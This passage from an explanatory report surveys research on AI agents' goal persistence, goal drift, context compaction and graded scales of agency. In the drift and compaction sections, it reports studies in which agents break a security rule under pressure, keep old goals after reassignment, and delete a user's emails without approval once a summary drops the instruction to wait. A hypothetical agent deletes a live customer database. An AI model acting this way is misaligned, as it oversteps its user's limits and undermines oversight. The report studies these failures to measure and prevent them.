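We can predict when OpenClaw will next wake from its timer, and attributing to it a desire to check the inbox adds nothing to that prediction. Attributing beliefs and goals to it becomes useful for predicting which email it will mention.

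The strong notion of agency also requires the four weak properties, so a "yes" here isn't enough to make either system a strong agent. Claude Code and OpenClaw both scored only "in part" on reactivity, proactiveness and social ability, so neither qualifies under the strict rule.

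## Measuring goal persistence

The strong notion of agency includes intention, and an intention isn't much use unless it lasts. But none of the four properties in the weak notion requires a system to keep a goal. Wooldridge and Jennings require goal-directed behaviour but don't say how long a goal must last. Rationality, an attribute that belongs to neither notion, only requires an agent to act on its current goals. A system that started a new project every ten minutes and finished none could meet all these requirements. Other agent theorists had already defined what keeping a goal means, and their definition is still a good basis for a test.

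### Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, set out the conditions under which an agent can drop a goal. They defined a persistent goal like this:

P-GOAL(x, p) = GOAL(x, LATER p) ∧ BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p), ¬GOAL(x, LATER p))

Here x is the agent and p is what it wants to bring about. Suppose x is an assistant and p is that its user, Maria, has a visa. The definition has three clauses:

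- GOAL(x, LATER p) means that the assistant wants Maria to have a visa at some later time.
- BEL(x, ¬p) means that the assistant believes she doesn't have one yet.
- The BEFORE clause limits when the assistant can drop the goal. The symbol □ means "always, from now on", so BEL(x, □¬p) is the belief that Maria will never get a visa. The assistant must come to believe either this or that she already has the visa before it stops wanting her to have one.

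Boredom, distraction and forgetting are therefore not acceptable reasons to stop. The agent must also keep going if Maria cancels her trip, which would be a serious flaw in an assistant. Cohen and Levesque also define a version in which the goal depends on a further condition, such as Maria still wanting the visa. The agent can drop the goal once it believes this condition no longer holds, so this version suits software that works for somebody else.

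The definition is hard to use as a test because it depends on the agent's beliefs. An assistant that misreads an email and concludes that the visa has arrived can drop the goal without violating the definition. An evaluator who can't see the agent's beliefs has to check whether Maria really has a visa.

The definition also doesn't specify how often an agent should check whether its goal is still possible. An agent that never checks will never believe the goal is impossible, so it can keep trying forever and still satisfy all three clauses.

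### Bold and cautious agents

In 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested how often an agent should reconsider its plans. They used a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid that Pollack and Ringuette had described a year earlier in *Introducing the Tileworld*. Holes open and close on the grid, and a robot scores points by reaching them in time. The grid keeps changing while the robot plans its route.

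Kinny and Georgeff compared bold agents, which carried out a whole plan before reconsidering it, with cautious agents, which reconsidered at every opportunity. They measured effectiveness as the points an agent scored divided by the points it could have scored by reaching every hole, and they varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent's speed.

Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents wasted time reconsidering plans that were still good. Cautious agents did better when it changed quickly, because they noticed when a hole had closed or a better one had opened.

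An invented example shows why. Suppose planning takes one unit of time, each move also takes one, and the nearest hole is ten moves away. The bold agent plans once and arrives after 11 units. The cautious agent plans before every move and arrives after 20, so it misses a hole that closes after 15. But suppose the hole closes after 6 units and another then opens three moves from the cautious agent. The cautious agent reaches the new hole after 12 units. The bold agent arrives at the old location after 11, finds nothing there, and still has to plan a route to another hole.

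More persistence is not always better, and a persistence score means little without some idea of how quickly the agent's situation changes. An agent that books travel during a rail strike needs to reconsider its plans more often than one that builds software from a fixed specification.

### Goal drift in a simulated fund

Research on language models has mostly studied goal drift, an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt set one goal, either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Over 30 simulated quarters, the models received news articles and stakeholder emails that favoured the other goal but never directly instructed them to change goals.

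The researchers scored drift by comparing the share of the budget that went into suitable stocks with and without this pressure. A model that invested 80% in suitable stocks without pressure and 60% with it had a drift score of 0.2, out of a maximum of 1.

When the prompt simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the more capable models in the test, drifted furthest from the profit goal. A stronger prompt, which made profit the "one and only goal" and told the model to ignore emissions, almost eliminated the drift. Some of the original drift may therefore have come from how the models interpreted the goal. A fund manager with a general instruction to maximise profits might reasonably listen to investors who want cleaner stocks.

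The models did worse when they had to switch goals. In this version, they were instructed to pursue profits until the fund reached a certain size and then to minimise emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought unsuitable stocks after the switch in 240 runs, even when the first phase had lasted 64 quarters. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a first phase of only 16 quarters. The models were generally worse at selling their old stocks than at choosing new ones, so they were still partly pursuing the first goal.

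Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the pressure test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Apart from minor fluctuations, none of the newer models drifted over 30 steps. The researchers then had each model take over for ten steps from a transcript in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the goal. A scorer who tests an agent only from a clean start could easily miss this weakness, which matters when one model continues another's work.

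Menon and colleagues also tested for the opposite failure, in which a model keeps its old goal after being given a new one. After the models had spent 15 steps maximising profit, the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt to minimising emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently failed to adopt the new goal, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning usually adopted it. A test that rewarded only keeping the first goal would have ranked these models in the wrong order.

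Another of their tests shows that a low drift score doesn't always mean good behaviour. The models had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones in an emergency room, under pressure to treat the sickest first. Drift was the share of possible ordering errors that occurred in the queue. A queue with one uninsured patient between two insured ones contained one of two possible errors, so its drift was 0.5. Most of the newer models had low scores, which means they kept putting insured patients ahead of sicker ones.

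### Drift in coding work

The fund is an artificial setting with a forced choice between two goals. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) used a setting closer to ordinary work in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*. Their agents had to follow a rule in their standing instructions while adding 12 features to a program, one after another. The code contained increasingly urgent comments against the rule. For example, one rule required the agent to save time by relying on an earlier login check, while the comments called for a fresh check before each sensitive operation.

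By the ninth task, GPT-5 mini broke this rule in all ten runs, Grok Code Fast 1 in one, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in none. When the researchers reversed the rule and the comments, so that the comments argued for speed over security, GPT-5 mini mostly kept to the reversed rule. It was much easier to push towards security than away from it, so testing the pressure in only one direction would give a misleading score. The rule also constrained how the agents did the job, and they could break it while still adding the features.

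Agents keep to their goals much better in longer jobs without this pressure. In *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026), coding agents built 108 browser games from written specifications. A typical build took several hours and around a thousand tool calls, during which the scaffold shortened the conversation several times. The researchers divided each run into quarters, sampled operations from each quarter, and had a model judge whether each operation still served the task. It judged that between 96% and 100% did for GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3.

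Kimi K3 scored lowest in the first quarter of large tasks (84.5%) and recovered to 96.2% by the last. Gradual forgetting would produce the opposite pattern. Most of its violations were procedural, such as starting to code when it was only supposed to plan.

But an agent can stay on task without finishing. The agents were told to keep building and testing until the game met every acceptance criterion, yet the best agent's games earned only 64.7 out of 100 on the functional tests. Goal retention in this study shows that the agent was working on the right thing, but not that it kept going until the thing was done, which Cohen and Levesque's definition requires.

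### How an agent loses its goal

One explanation for drift is that the user's instruction is at the start of the transcript and gets further away as the transcript grows. Arike and colleagues tested this by replacing the first phase of the fund simulation with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift was much lower in nearly every case, so distance alone explains little of it.

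Arike and colleagues then kept the user messages but replaced the model's own earlier responses with random strings. Drift rose with the number of these responses, which suggests that models copy the recent pattern in the transcript. Most of the correlations were not statistically significant, so they call this evidence only suggestive. The results with GPT-4o mini's transcripts fit the same explanation, because the models that took over often continued the behavior in them.

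Summaries are a separate problem. In most scaffolds, the model writes the summary that replaces a long transcript, a process called compaction. Codex's prompt, which *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces, lists "Important context, constraints, or user preferences" among the things to include. Models leave a lot out even when given a similar instruction.

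*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) counts the rules lost when an agent's context is summarized. In one benchmark, agents had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. The first summary left out an average of 0.92 rules, and the tenth left out 1.93. Once a rule was gone, nothing restored it. Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51 rules per summary, compared with 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

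The goal mostly survived because the agent could work it out from its own files. Salle and colleagues found the same difference in 44 coding sessions with real users. The summaries lost 6.2% of the users' requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of their instructions about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. A benchmark that checks only the finished product may not detect these losses.

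In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails to delete, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, a message such as "continue" led it to delete emails without approval in 30 sessions. The compaction summary had left out the instruction in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 sessions (8%) in which the summary had kept it. Repeating the instruction after compaction cut the sessions with deletions from 30 to 13.

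*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) names two failures that look the same from outside. In commitment drift, the goal is missing from the text the model receives. In binding drift, the goal is there, but the model fails to connect it to the thing it applies to. A scorer with access to the logs can check whether the goal was missing by reading the model's input just before the failure. The scaffold can put back a missing goal, but repeating one that was already there may not be enough.

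Lost text doesn't explain every breakdown. In Vending-Bench, the simulated business, every model had some runs that went badly wrong and rarely recovered. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) notes that these breakdowns did not clearly correlate with the context window filling up.

### When the scaffold supplies the persistence

A scaffold can prevent some of these failures without any change to the model. The scaffold in *RECAP* (2026) keeps the original task prompt after each compaction and adds the summary to it, so the agent still has the goal even if the summary omits it. Wang and colleagues' tool extracts constraints and stores them separately. In their tests, ordinary summaries preserved only 17% of the constraints, compared with over 90% with the tool.

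A scaffold can also keep the model from stopping. Because agents tend to stop early, Salle and colleagues used a scaffold for one of their benchmarks that responds to any message without a tool call by telling the agent to take the next step. Osmani describes similar features in commercial products, Codex's Goal mode and Claude Code's "/goal" command, which keep an agent working until it meets a condition, such as a web page becoming usable in under one second. He warns that the condition has to be something software can measure.

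Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Push Your Agent*, measured how much difference the scaffold makes. Their agents had to find a set number of items in a code repository, between 10 and 100, and a checker counted the valid ones. The researchers ran each model in three scaffolds. One let the model stop whenever it liked. Another blocked it from finishing early. The last also recorded which items the model had submitted and which pages it had searched, and steered it away from repeating itself. The table shows the share of 36 tasks that each model completed:

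| Model | Can stop freely | Can't finish early | Can't finish early, and scaffold tracks progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.8% | 8.3% | 72.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.6% | 33.3% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.6% | 47.2% | 69.4% |

GPT-4.1 mini with progress tracking did far better than GPT-5.4 without it, so a persistence score measures the whole system. Reporting only that GPT-4.1 mini scored 72% would mislead anyone who planned to use that model in a different system.

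Blocking an early finish helped much less than tracking progress, because a model that can't stop may resubmit the same items. Tracking therefore helped models search as well as persist. Generic memory software brought GPT-5.4 to the same 72.2%, but did little for GPT-4.1 mini.

Finished products also had trouble with large counts. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4 completed many of the 50-item tasks, but only three of nine in each condition when the target was 100. Adding a checklist to the prompt didn't help. Both models are now several releases old, so the tests would need to be repeated on current versions.

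These scaffolds have limits. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an agent may not follow its plan, and that a check at the end may find a deviation only after the agent has wasted a lot of work. If a check's condition is impossible to meet, a scaffold that requires the agent to pass it before stopping will keep the agent working until the budget runs out.

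### A test for persistence

A persistence test has to look for two opposite errors: dropping a goal too soon and holding it too long. Suppose an agent has to book a room for 60 people on 14 May for under €2,000. An evaluator could set up these six situations:

| What happens | Correct response | Error |
|---|---|---|
| The search takes a long time | Keeps looking until it books a room | Drops too soon: stops, or reports a booking that doesn't exist |
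| Emails recommend a hotel at €3,000 | Keeps to the limit | Drops too soon: books the hotel |
| The scaffold summarises the conversation | Keeps to the date, size and limit | Drops too soon: books a room that breaks one of them |
| A colleague books a suitable room | Stops | Holds too long: books a second room |
| Every suitable room costs over €2,000 | Reports that the goal is impossible | Holds too long: keeps searching |
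| The user cancels the event | Stops | Holds too long: books a room anyway |

The test could then go as follows:

1. Write the goal as a condition that somebody other than the agent can check, such as a booking in the venue's own system. An agent's report that it has finished is only a claim.
2. Record the model, the scaffold and its settings, including anything that repeats the goal or calls the model again.
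3. Run each situation many times. A system that fails 14% of the time still has about a one in twenty chance of passing 20 runs in a row.
4. Report the two error rates separately. An agent that never gives up would never make the first error and would always make the second. If nine-tenths of the situations called for continuing, it would score 90% overall.
5. To find out how much the model contributes, turn off the scaffold's support and repeat the test.

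Changes of plan are the hardest cases to judge. On large games in Bai and colleagues' study, the share of GPT-6.1 Sol's operations that followed its original plan fell from 100% to 91.4% in the last quarter, though all its operations still served the goal. Most departures were for work approved after the agent wrote the plan. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) calls distinguishing such adaptation from drift an open problem and finds no standard criterion for goal maintenance. A reasonable working rule is to compare the agent's behaviour with the current goal, including any changes its owner approved. By this rule, an agent booking a hotel adapts if it picks a different room because the first one flooded, but drifts if it raises the price limit because a hotel's email was persuasive.

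### Marks for the four systems

A system scores "yes" for persistence if, as configured, it keeps a goal until it achieves it, finds it impossible or is told to cancel it, and then stops. It scores "in part" if it does this only for some goals or with certain settings. Persistence isn't on the 1995 list, so these scores don't affect whether a system counts as a weak agent.

| System | What keeps the goal | Likely error | Persistence |
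|---|---|---|---|
| Xbiff | Fixed code | Can't recognise that its job is over | No |
| Chat model without tools | The developer, who resends the conversation | Stops after one reply | No |
| Claude Code | The transcript and its summaries, during a turn | Stops too soon on long counts; loses rules | In part |
| OpenClaw | The checklist file, if somebody wrote the goal there | Loses goals that exist only in a chat | In part |

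Xbiff can check a mailbox for years, but it has no goal it could complete. A scorer who cares only about steady behaviour might mark it "in part", but would then have to mark a clock the same way.

The chat model may follow an instruction perfectly within one reply, but any persistence over a longer job comes from the developer.

Claude Code's mark would rise to "yes" for goals with a measurable end if the user set them with "/goal" and the agent also stopped in the three situations where it should. Its default mark is based partly on results for Sonnet 4.6, and a current model might get a "yes" without the command.

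OpenClaw can keep a checklist item for months, but a goal that the owner mentioned only in a chat may lapse, because the default heartbeat prompt rules out inferring tasks from old conversations. The checklist can also make OpenClaw hold a goal too long. An item such as "tell me if the conference replies" stays on the list after the reply arrives, until somebody removes it. Anyone who gives OpenClaw access to an inbox should repeat Wang and colleagues' deletion test, because a summary could leave out an instruction to wait for approval.

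## Grading agency by degree

Claude Code and OpenClaw get the same marks on all six criteria: "yes" for autonomy and the mentalistic criteria, and "in part" for the rest. Yet Claude Code stops when it finishes a job, while OpenClaw wakes 48 times a day whether or not anyone has written to it. A scale of three marks is too coarse to show this difference. Since 2023, many researchers have treated agency as a matter of degree, or "agenticness", and graded it along several dimensions. Most of them were writing about governance and chose dimensions that help people decide how closely to supervise a system, leaving out some of the properties that mattered to engineers in 1995.

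### The first dimensions

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, avoided a yes-or-no definition. They listed four characteristics that make a system more agentic, especially in combination:

- **Underspecification** is the degree to which a system can reach a goal without concrete instructions on how to reach it.
- **Directness of impact** is the degree to which its actions affect the world without a human in the loop.
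- **Goal-directedness** is the degree to which it acts as if its designers had built or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- **Long-term planning** is the degree to which it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions that reach far ahead.

Chan and colleagues illustrate degrees of agency with a literature review. Someone using a search engine has to type the queries, choose the papers, read them and write the text. A more agentic system needs only the topic and does the searching itself. They say that autonomy corresponds most closely to directness of impact, but that neither is the same as agency. They call many factory robots autonomous but not agents, because the robots run for long periods without an operator but affect only the product they are making.

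The four characteristics have no defined levels, so a scorer can use them to compare two systems on the same task but can't grade either one. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a survey of deployed agents, used the same characteristics to explain which risks are specific to agents.

Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI also proposed four dimensions in 2023, which Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, lists as goal complexity, environmental complexity, adaptability and independent execution. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025) illustrate the first two in *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems*. A system that analyses an image, edits it on request and writes a caption has a more complex goal than one that only classifies images. A system that must cope with any board game faces a more complex environment than a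 chess program. Flehmig and colleagues also place ChatGPT and an image-processing model on a chart with one axis per dimension, but the chart is qualitative and they don't explain how to measure a position on it.

### Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four scales

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) graded agency by level in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. They compared seven definitions of an agent from computer science and drew four properties from them: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. They concede that not every definition mentions generality.

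One of the seven definitions comes from Wooldridge's textbook chapter. It covers agents in general rather than only intelligent ones, so it leaves out reactivity, proactiveness and social ability. This may help explain why two of those three have no scale of their own.

Each property has six levels, from 0 to 5. The table paraphrases three of the scales. The "principal" is whoever the agent works for, usually a person.

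| Level | Autonomy (A) | Goal complexity (GC) | Generality (G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Depends entirely on the principal | Pursues no goal | Can't do a task in any domain |
| 1 | Does one automated task; the principal directly oversees the rest | Pursues one goal fairly directly | Masters one task, such as a single game |
| 2 | Does a range of tasks; the principal must be ready to take over | Pursues one goal through a more complex sequence of actions | Masters closely related tasks, such as board games |
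| 3 | Does most tasks; the principal gives input on critical decisions | Breaks a complex goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | Works across domains that need different cognitive abilities |
| 4 | Does all tasks in certain circumstances; the principal keeps oversight outside them | Balances and sequences many subgoals, some of them hard | Works across most human cognitive domains |
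| 5 | Does all tasks without oversight or control | Also generates its own goals without limit and interprets vague objectives | Does all human cognitive tasks |

The autonomy levels are adapted from a scale that car engineers use for self-driving vehicles. For goal complexity, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare a goal to a maze, which is harder if the path is longer, each junction offers more choices, or the walker has to do several things at once. Constraints also add complexity, so a search drone that must cover a lot of ground, save energy and avoid hazards has a more complex goal than one that only has to cover ground. They suggest approximating complexity by the length of the plan a task requires, measured against the effort the task takes people.

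The fourth property, efficacy, combines how much the agent can change its environment with how consequential that environment is. An agent that only observes changes nothing, while a constrained one causes small and usually temporary effects. Intermediate impact means substantial, lasting change, and comprehensive impact approaches full control. The environment can be simulated, mediated or physical. A simulated environment is controlled and can often be reset. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the world only through people who act on its output. In a physical environment, it handles tangible objects directly.

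| Environment | Only observes | Constrained impact | Intermediate impact | Comprehensive impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

If the three kinds of impact are numbered 1 to 3 from constrained to comprehensive, and the three environments 1 to 3 from simulated to physical, the efficacy level in the matrix is the sum of the two numbers minus one. A step up in environment therefore always counts the same as a step up in impact, which is a strong assumption. For example, an agent with total control of a video game has the same level, E.3, as a robot that can nudge one real valve. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call the matrix a heuristic, and say that its weightings may need adjusting and that it could also include speed, scale or reversibility.

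They then score four systems, which they call giving each an "agentic profile":

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go | A.3 | E.1 | GC.2 | G.1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | A.2 | E.2 | GC.3 | G.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | A.3 | E.3 | GC.4 | G.3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | A.4 | E.4 | GC.4 | G.2 |

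The Waymo car gets A.4 because it drives without human control but may ask for remote help in unusual cases. It gets GC.4 because it balances safety, speed and comfort, and only G.2 because it only drives. ChatGPT-3.5 gets E.2 because its replies can influence what people think and do, though it can't act on anything itself.

Some of the scores don't fit the level descriptions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give ChatGPT-3.5 GC.3, the level for systems that break a complex goal into subgoals, but then say that it lacks the reasoning to do this when goals are sufficiently complex. They give AlphaGo A.3 because people start and end its games and deal with technical problems. But AlphaGo chooses every move in a game by itself, which seems to fit A.4, "all tasks in certain circumstances". The 1995 criterion allows a person to start the run, so that would not lower AlphaGo's score.

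Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that a profile belongs to a system in a particular deployment and can change when a developer adds tools or memory. Other researchers already use the four dimensions without the levels. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) defines agents by the dimensions before reviewing more than 1,300 benchmark papers. Grading agents was not necessary for that review, but a scorer cannot learn a system's level from this kind of citation.

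### Scales for autonomy alone

Scales of automation are much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. The framework sorts agents by risk using five levels from Feng, McDonald and Zhang's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025).

Feng and colleagues grade autonomy by the role left to the user. They illustrate their levels with an agent whose user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States:

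1. **Operator.** The user does the research. The agent suggests search terms and summarises a report when asked.
2. **Collaborator.** The agent drafts a plan, which the user edits. They divide the work, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time.
3. **Consultant.** The agent leads and asks the user which areas to explore further. The user can comment and pause it, but may not be able to take over or edit its output.
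4. **Approver.** The agent involves the user only when it is stuck or needs permission for something risky.
5. **Observer.** The user can read a log of what the agent does but can't change it.

Feng and colleagues' levels describe how an agent is set up to work, and the model, tools and computer are the same at every level. They therefore treat autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from the agent's capabilities. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels mostly describe what an agent can do. Claude Code in manual mode can still perform most tasks, so it might keep its A.3 rating on their scale, but it would drop towards the operator level on Feng and colleagues'.

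Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, which they define broadly as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that has only a calculator but runs all day without supervision has high autonomy and low agency, while one that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. Their definition allows the user to be another AI agent. This helps with the "others" in the 1995 wording, because a scorer can grade a worker agent by how much its manager agent is involved.

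*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* grades systems by how much control people cede to the model. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths that a developer wrote. At the third, it chooses a tool and the tool's inputs. At the fourth, it decides whether to continue and what to do next. At the highest, it writes and runs new code.

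*Defining AI Agents* describes two more scales. Morris and colleagues grade the role of the AI, from tool through consultant, collaborator and expert to fully autonomous agent. The OECD grades how far a system can act without a person's permission. At the lowest level the system only recommends actions. At the next two levels it acts with approval, then acts unless a person stops it. At the highest level it acts with no human involvement.

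One ordinary Claude Code session in the default mode lands in very different places on these scales:

| Scale | Claude Code's level | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | A.3, because the user still makes most planning decisions | Fourth of six |
| Feng and colleagues | Collaborator, because the user can edit the plan and take over | Second of five |
| Morris and colleagues | Consultant, because a person has to start it | Second of five |
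| OECD | Acts unless a person stops it | Third of four |
| *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* | Writes and runs new code | Fifth of five, or fourth if permission checks count as constraints |

"Level 2 autonomy" means little unless the scorer names the scale. The labels are just as easy to confuse as the numbers. "Consultant" is the user's role on Feng and colleagues' scale and the AI's role on Morris and colleagues' scale, so a "consultant-level" agent leads the work on the first and waits for a request on the second.

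### Minimum requirements and thresholds

Scales have a weakness that checklists don't. A thermostat can get a low score on every dimension and still count as slightly agentic, so the word "agent" excludes nothing. Bent's answer is to combine minimum requirements with a spectrum. To count as an agent, a system must meet three conditions:

- It has a measurable and lasting effect on its environment.
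- It pursues goals by planning and carrying out several steps, and adapts to circumstances.
- It keeps track of the state of its environment, and this record persists between interactions.

Only systems that pass get a grade of threshold, intermediate or advanced on each of five dimensions: environmental interaction, goal-directed behaviour, temporal coherence (keeping a consistent memory over time), learning and adaptation, and autonomy. Bent rates an assistant that manages a calendar, books travel and makes calls as intermediate on every dimension except learning and adaptation, where it is at the threshold because it only updates its record of the user's preferences.

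The requirements classify the four example systems much as most people would. Xbiff fails because it doesn't plan. The chat model fails because it has no lasting effect on its environment and keeps no state between requests. Claude Code and OpenClaw pass if their files count as state. But Bent applies the requirements inconsistently, since he excludes the rule-based expert systems of earlier decades partly because they don't learn, although learning isn't one of the three requirements.

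The latest edition of the agent survey also uses thresholds. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, examined 95 candidates and included 30 products available at the end of 2025. Each had to meet all four criteria for agency, along with others for its importance and availability:

| Criterion | Minimum |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's A.3 |
| Goal complexity | Reliably makes at least three tool calls by itself, from a high-level request |
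| Environmental interaction | Can change things on a computer and choose its tools |
| Generality | Handles vague instructions and adapts to new tasks |

With these minimums, the scales become a checklist again, with clearer pass marks than the 1995 list had. Some of the pass marks are low. Staufer and colleagues give "make money" as an example of a high-level objective, but they require only three tool calls, and Claude Code made more than that in the short job of fixing auth.ts. Staufer and colleagues also treat A.3 as equivalent to Feng and colleagues' level 2. This fits Claude Code, but an agent that does most of the work and asks its principal about critical decisions sounds more like level 3.

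Staufer and colleagues found that the same product can cover several levels. They rated ordinary chat at level 1 and "deep research" features at levels 3 to 5. Browser agents mostly reached levels 4 and 5, because users can do little to steer them once they start. Business platforms were at levels 1 and 2 while a customer was designing an agent with AI help, but the finished agent often ran at levels 3 to 5, triggered by an event such as a new email. Part of that rise comes from the trigger, which doesn't affect autonomy under the 1995 criteria, so their level 5 is not equivalent to a "yes" for autonomy.

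These ratings come from public documents and some demonstrations, not from experiments. Only four of the 30 developers sent substantive corrections. The survey includes Claude Code but mentions OpenClaw only in passing.

### What happened to the 1990s properties

The table matches the older properties to the newer dimensions. "None" means that no dimension covers the property directly.

| Property | Chan and colleagues | Shavit and colleagues | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Bent |
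|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Directness of impact | Independent execution | Autonomy | Autonomy |
| Proactiveness | Underspecification, goal-directedness, long-term planning | Goal complexity | Goal complexity | Goal-directed behaviour |
| Reactivity | None | Adaptability, environmental complexity | Part of efficacy | Environmental interaction, learning and adaptation |
| Social ability | None | None | None | None |
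| Beliefs, desires and intentions | None | None | None | None |
| *New:* impact | Directness of impact | None | Efficacy | Environmental interaction |
| *New:* generality | None | Part of environmental complexity | Generality | None |

Autonomy is the only property that all four frameworks keep in a recognisable form. Proactiveness becomes goal complexity, which measures how well a system chooses subgoals but not whether it acts on its own initiative. The assistant that noticed its user's forgotten invoice was pursuing a simple goal, so it would get a low grade even though its initiative was very useful. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, a system gets credit for setting its own goals only at GC.5. That level combines this extreme ability with an ordinary one, interpreting vague objectives, which current agents do routinely.

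Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales omit the timeliness that the 1990s criterion of reactivity required. Efficacy includes perception but not how quickly an agent perceives something, so an agent that learns of a website crash at once and one that never learns of it could have the same profile. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* includes reactivity and proactivity in a separate list of functions, with nearly the 1995 wording, but does not use them to define its levels.

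Social ability is no longer a dimension, although governance researchers worry about agents that interact. Staufer and colleagues record it as technical compatibility. Of the 30 products they cover, 20 support the tool protocol MCP, and six, all business platforms, support the agent-to-agent protocol A2A. These counts don't measure whether an agent can negotiate.

Chan and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, deliberately leave out mental states. Goal-directedness, for example, requires only that a system act as if it had an objective. This avoids the arguments about role play and real beliefs, but legal questions often depend on whether somebody acted intentionally. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) therefore reintroduced mental terms as matters of degree, in a test described in *Defining AI Agents*. They drew on American case law and philosophy to define five aspects of intentional behaviour,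 each scored from 0 to 4: purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence.

Two of these scores would cause trouble. A volition score of 0 means that a system depends entirely on prompts, and a 3 means that it starts multi-step plans by itself. Claude Code in an interactive session fits both descriptions, since it waits for a prompt and then plans its own steps. The temporal commitment score rises as a system holds its goals through longer tasks and more interference. But the published levels don't penalize holding a goal too long, so an agent that books a room for an event that has already been cancelled could score well.

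### An agent on live servers

Suppose a coding agent has the credentials for a company's live servers and deletes a customer database. The deletion is a substantial and lasting change, so the agent's impact is intermediate. The environment is harder to classify because it fits none of the three categories. It isn't simulated, because nobody can simply reset it. It isn't mediated, because no human acted on the agent's output. It isn't physical, because the agent handled no tangible objects. The agent's efficacy could be E.2, E.3 or E.4, depending on which definition the scorer stretches to fit the case.

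Kasirzadeh and Gabriel ran into this problem. They rated Claude 3.5 Sonnet E.3 because they judged that it acts mainly in a mediated environment, but they noted that it can also affect the world more directly by operating a computer. One of their examples of high efficacy, a financial agent that can make trades worth millions of dollars, doesn't fit any of the three types either.

They distinguish environments by how long changes persist, whether anyone can reverse them, and how they affect others. A workable rule based on these distinctions is to score a live digital system as physical if people outside the project depend on it and nobody can fully undo the agent's changes. The agent would then score E.4 on the live database and E.2 on a copy on a test machine. The scorer should record the environment type chosen and why, because someone else could reasonably choose differently.

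### The four systems on both sets of criteria

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel didn't score the four worked systems, so the levels in the last four rows are new. They follow precedents in the published profiles where possible. They describe the systems as of late 2026, with the same settings as the earlier marks.

| | Xbiff | Chat model without tools | Claude Code | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy (1995) | In part | No | Yes | Yes |
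| Reactivity | Yes | No | In part | In part |
| Proactiveness | No | No | In part | In part |
| Social ability | No | In part | In part | In part |
| Mentalistic criteria | No | In part | Yes | Yes |
| Persistence | No | No | In part | In part |
| Autonomy level | A.1 | A.2 | A.3 | A.3 to A.4 |
| Efficacy level | E.2 | E.2 | E.3 | E.3 |
| Goal complexity level | GC.1 | GC.4 | GC.4 | GC.4 |
| Generality level | G.1 | G.4 | G.4 | G.4 |

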